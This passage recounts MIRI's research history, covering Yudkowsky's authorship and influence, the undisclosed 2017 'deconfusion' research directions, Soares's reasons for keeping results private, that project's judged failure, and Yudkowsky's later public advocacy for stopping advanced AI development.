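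Authorship also doesn't reliably show who had the ideas. Only Soares and Fallenstein are named as authors on the main paper of the agent foundations agenda, but Soares said in 2016 that Yudkowsky had drafted the agenda with them. Yudkowsky usually formulated the problems for the early workshops, and other people wrote up many of the results. He was the second of four authors on the machine-learning agenda, after Taylor, who led it. Functional decision theory is the only one of the 33 articles on which his name comes first.

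### Who decided what to work on

None of this shows that Yudkowsky was in charge of the research. MIRI's April 2017 strategy post, which does not mention him, states that Soares set the organization's strategy and was responsible for the ideas in the post. Taylor had designed the machine-learning agenda, and Garrabrant revised the older one.

Yudkowsky's influence was less formal. Someone else decided how MIRI spent its money, but the institute adopted several of his ideas, including the case for building a limited AI first. When MIRI told donors in December 2017 that its view of the future had changed, it referred them to its April strategy and his "Fire Alarm" essay for the reasons.

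By 2016 and 2017, Yudkowsky had certainly taken on more of the explaining. He also helped set MIRI's direction, but held no post that gave him the final say. It is unclear whether he had also given up research, because MIRI did not publish all of its work.

### The research directions begun in 2017

In November 2018 Soares (2018) gave a fuller account, in *2018 update*, of the exploratory research that MIRI had begun in private the year before. He traced the new directions to separate ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself. Fallenstein had begun the forerunner of the work about three years before, and Soares wrote as though she was still involved. He did not name a leader or say who had which idea.

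The most ambitious aim was to find a new basis for optimization. In ordinary machine learning, gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the score. It works on a huge variety of problems, but the resulting system is hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose results people could understand from the start. MIRI did not expect the new method to be faster or more efficient, and Soares joked that it would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

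A related aim was to find parts of thinking that could be transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The staff also wanted to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with logicians, and often thought about it in terms of type theory, although MIRI had failed to hire a type theorist after the 2015 fundraiser.

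Soares called the purpose of all this "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. As a ten-year-old he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. These questions stopped troubling him once he learned concepts that mathematicians had taken centuries to work out. He thought people were still as confused about ideas like "optimization" and "goal" as they had been about infinity before those concepts existed. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2018 in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue set in a world where people try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus.

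This sensibly describes what logical induction and functional decision theory had done. It also makes progress hard to check. Others can test whether a new algorithm runs, but they have to rely mainly on the researchers' own reports of whether they have become less confused. Soares conceded that, for the moment, the case for the work rested mostly on abstract arguments.

Soares gave one new reason for keeping the results private. He could not tell in advance whether MIRI's discoveries would only make systems more reliable or would also make them more powerful, so he preferred to wait. Interval arithmetic is an example of the first kind. It replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which shows the user how large the rounding error could be. It doesn't speed anything up, and publishing it could do no harm. Probability theory began as a way to think clearly, but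 it later helped people invent machine learning.

MIRI therefore published almost nothing technical about these directions. Even a result on the tiling problem, one of its oldest public problems, was delayed. Soares wrote that he had solved the original version of the problem while working on the new research, and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." In that autumn's fundraising post, MIRI also described the paper as forthcoming and ranked it above its smaller recent results. The paper was still missing from MIRI's publication list in June 2026.

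The clearest evidence of Yudkowsky's part in the project came only when it ended. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it "to continue focusing our main efforts there". Yudkowsky's main effort had therefore gone into this research for at least some of the time since 2017, so he had not left research to the mathematicians to become a writer. He stopped putting his name on papers partly because Soares and Fallenstein wrote them and partly because the project he cared most about did not produce any. It is less clear how he divided his time in 2017, when he was also writing a book and several long essays.

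### What MIRI thought of the work later

In December 2019 the staff still reported steady progress, though they were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares judged that the project had "largely failed". He could not say whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. The project had also moved too slowly for people who thought AGI might be close. Some researchers left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

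Outsiders cannot tell which of his three explanations is right, because they have never seen the research. His verdict is at least more believable than a favorable one would have been, since he was telling donors that his own ideas had not worked. The failure did not make him or Yudkowsky more hopeful about anyone else's approach. Agent foundations research continued, and MIRI named Garrabrant's and Kosoy's papers as its most interesting public work of 2020. MIRI quoted the verdict on the 2017 project again when it explained its new priorities in 2024.

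By then Yudkowsky chaired the board and spent much of his time arguing in public that governments should stop the development of AI more capable than people. He and Soares made that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. In June 2026, "Functional Decision Theory" was still his most recent article on MIRI's publication list.
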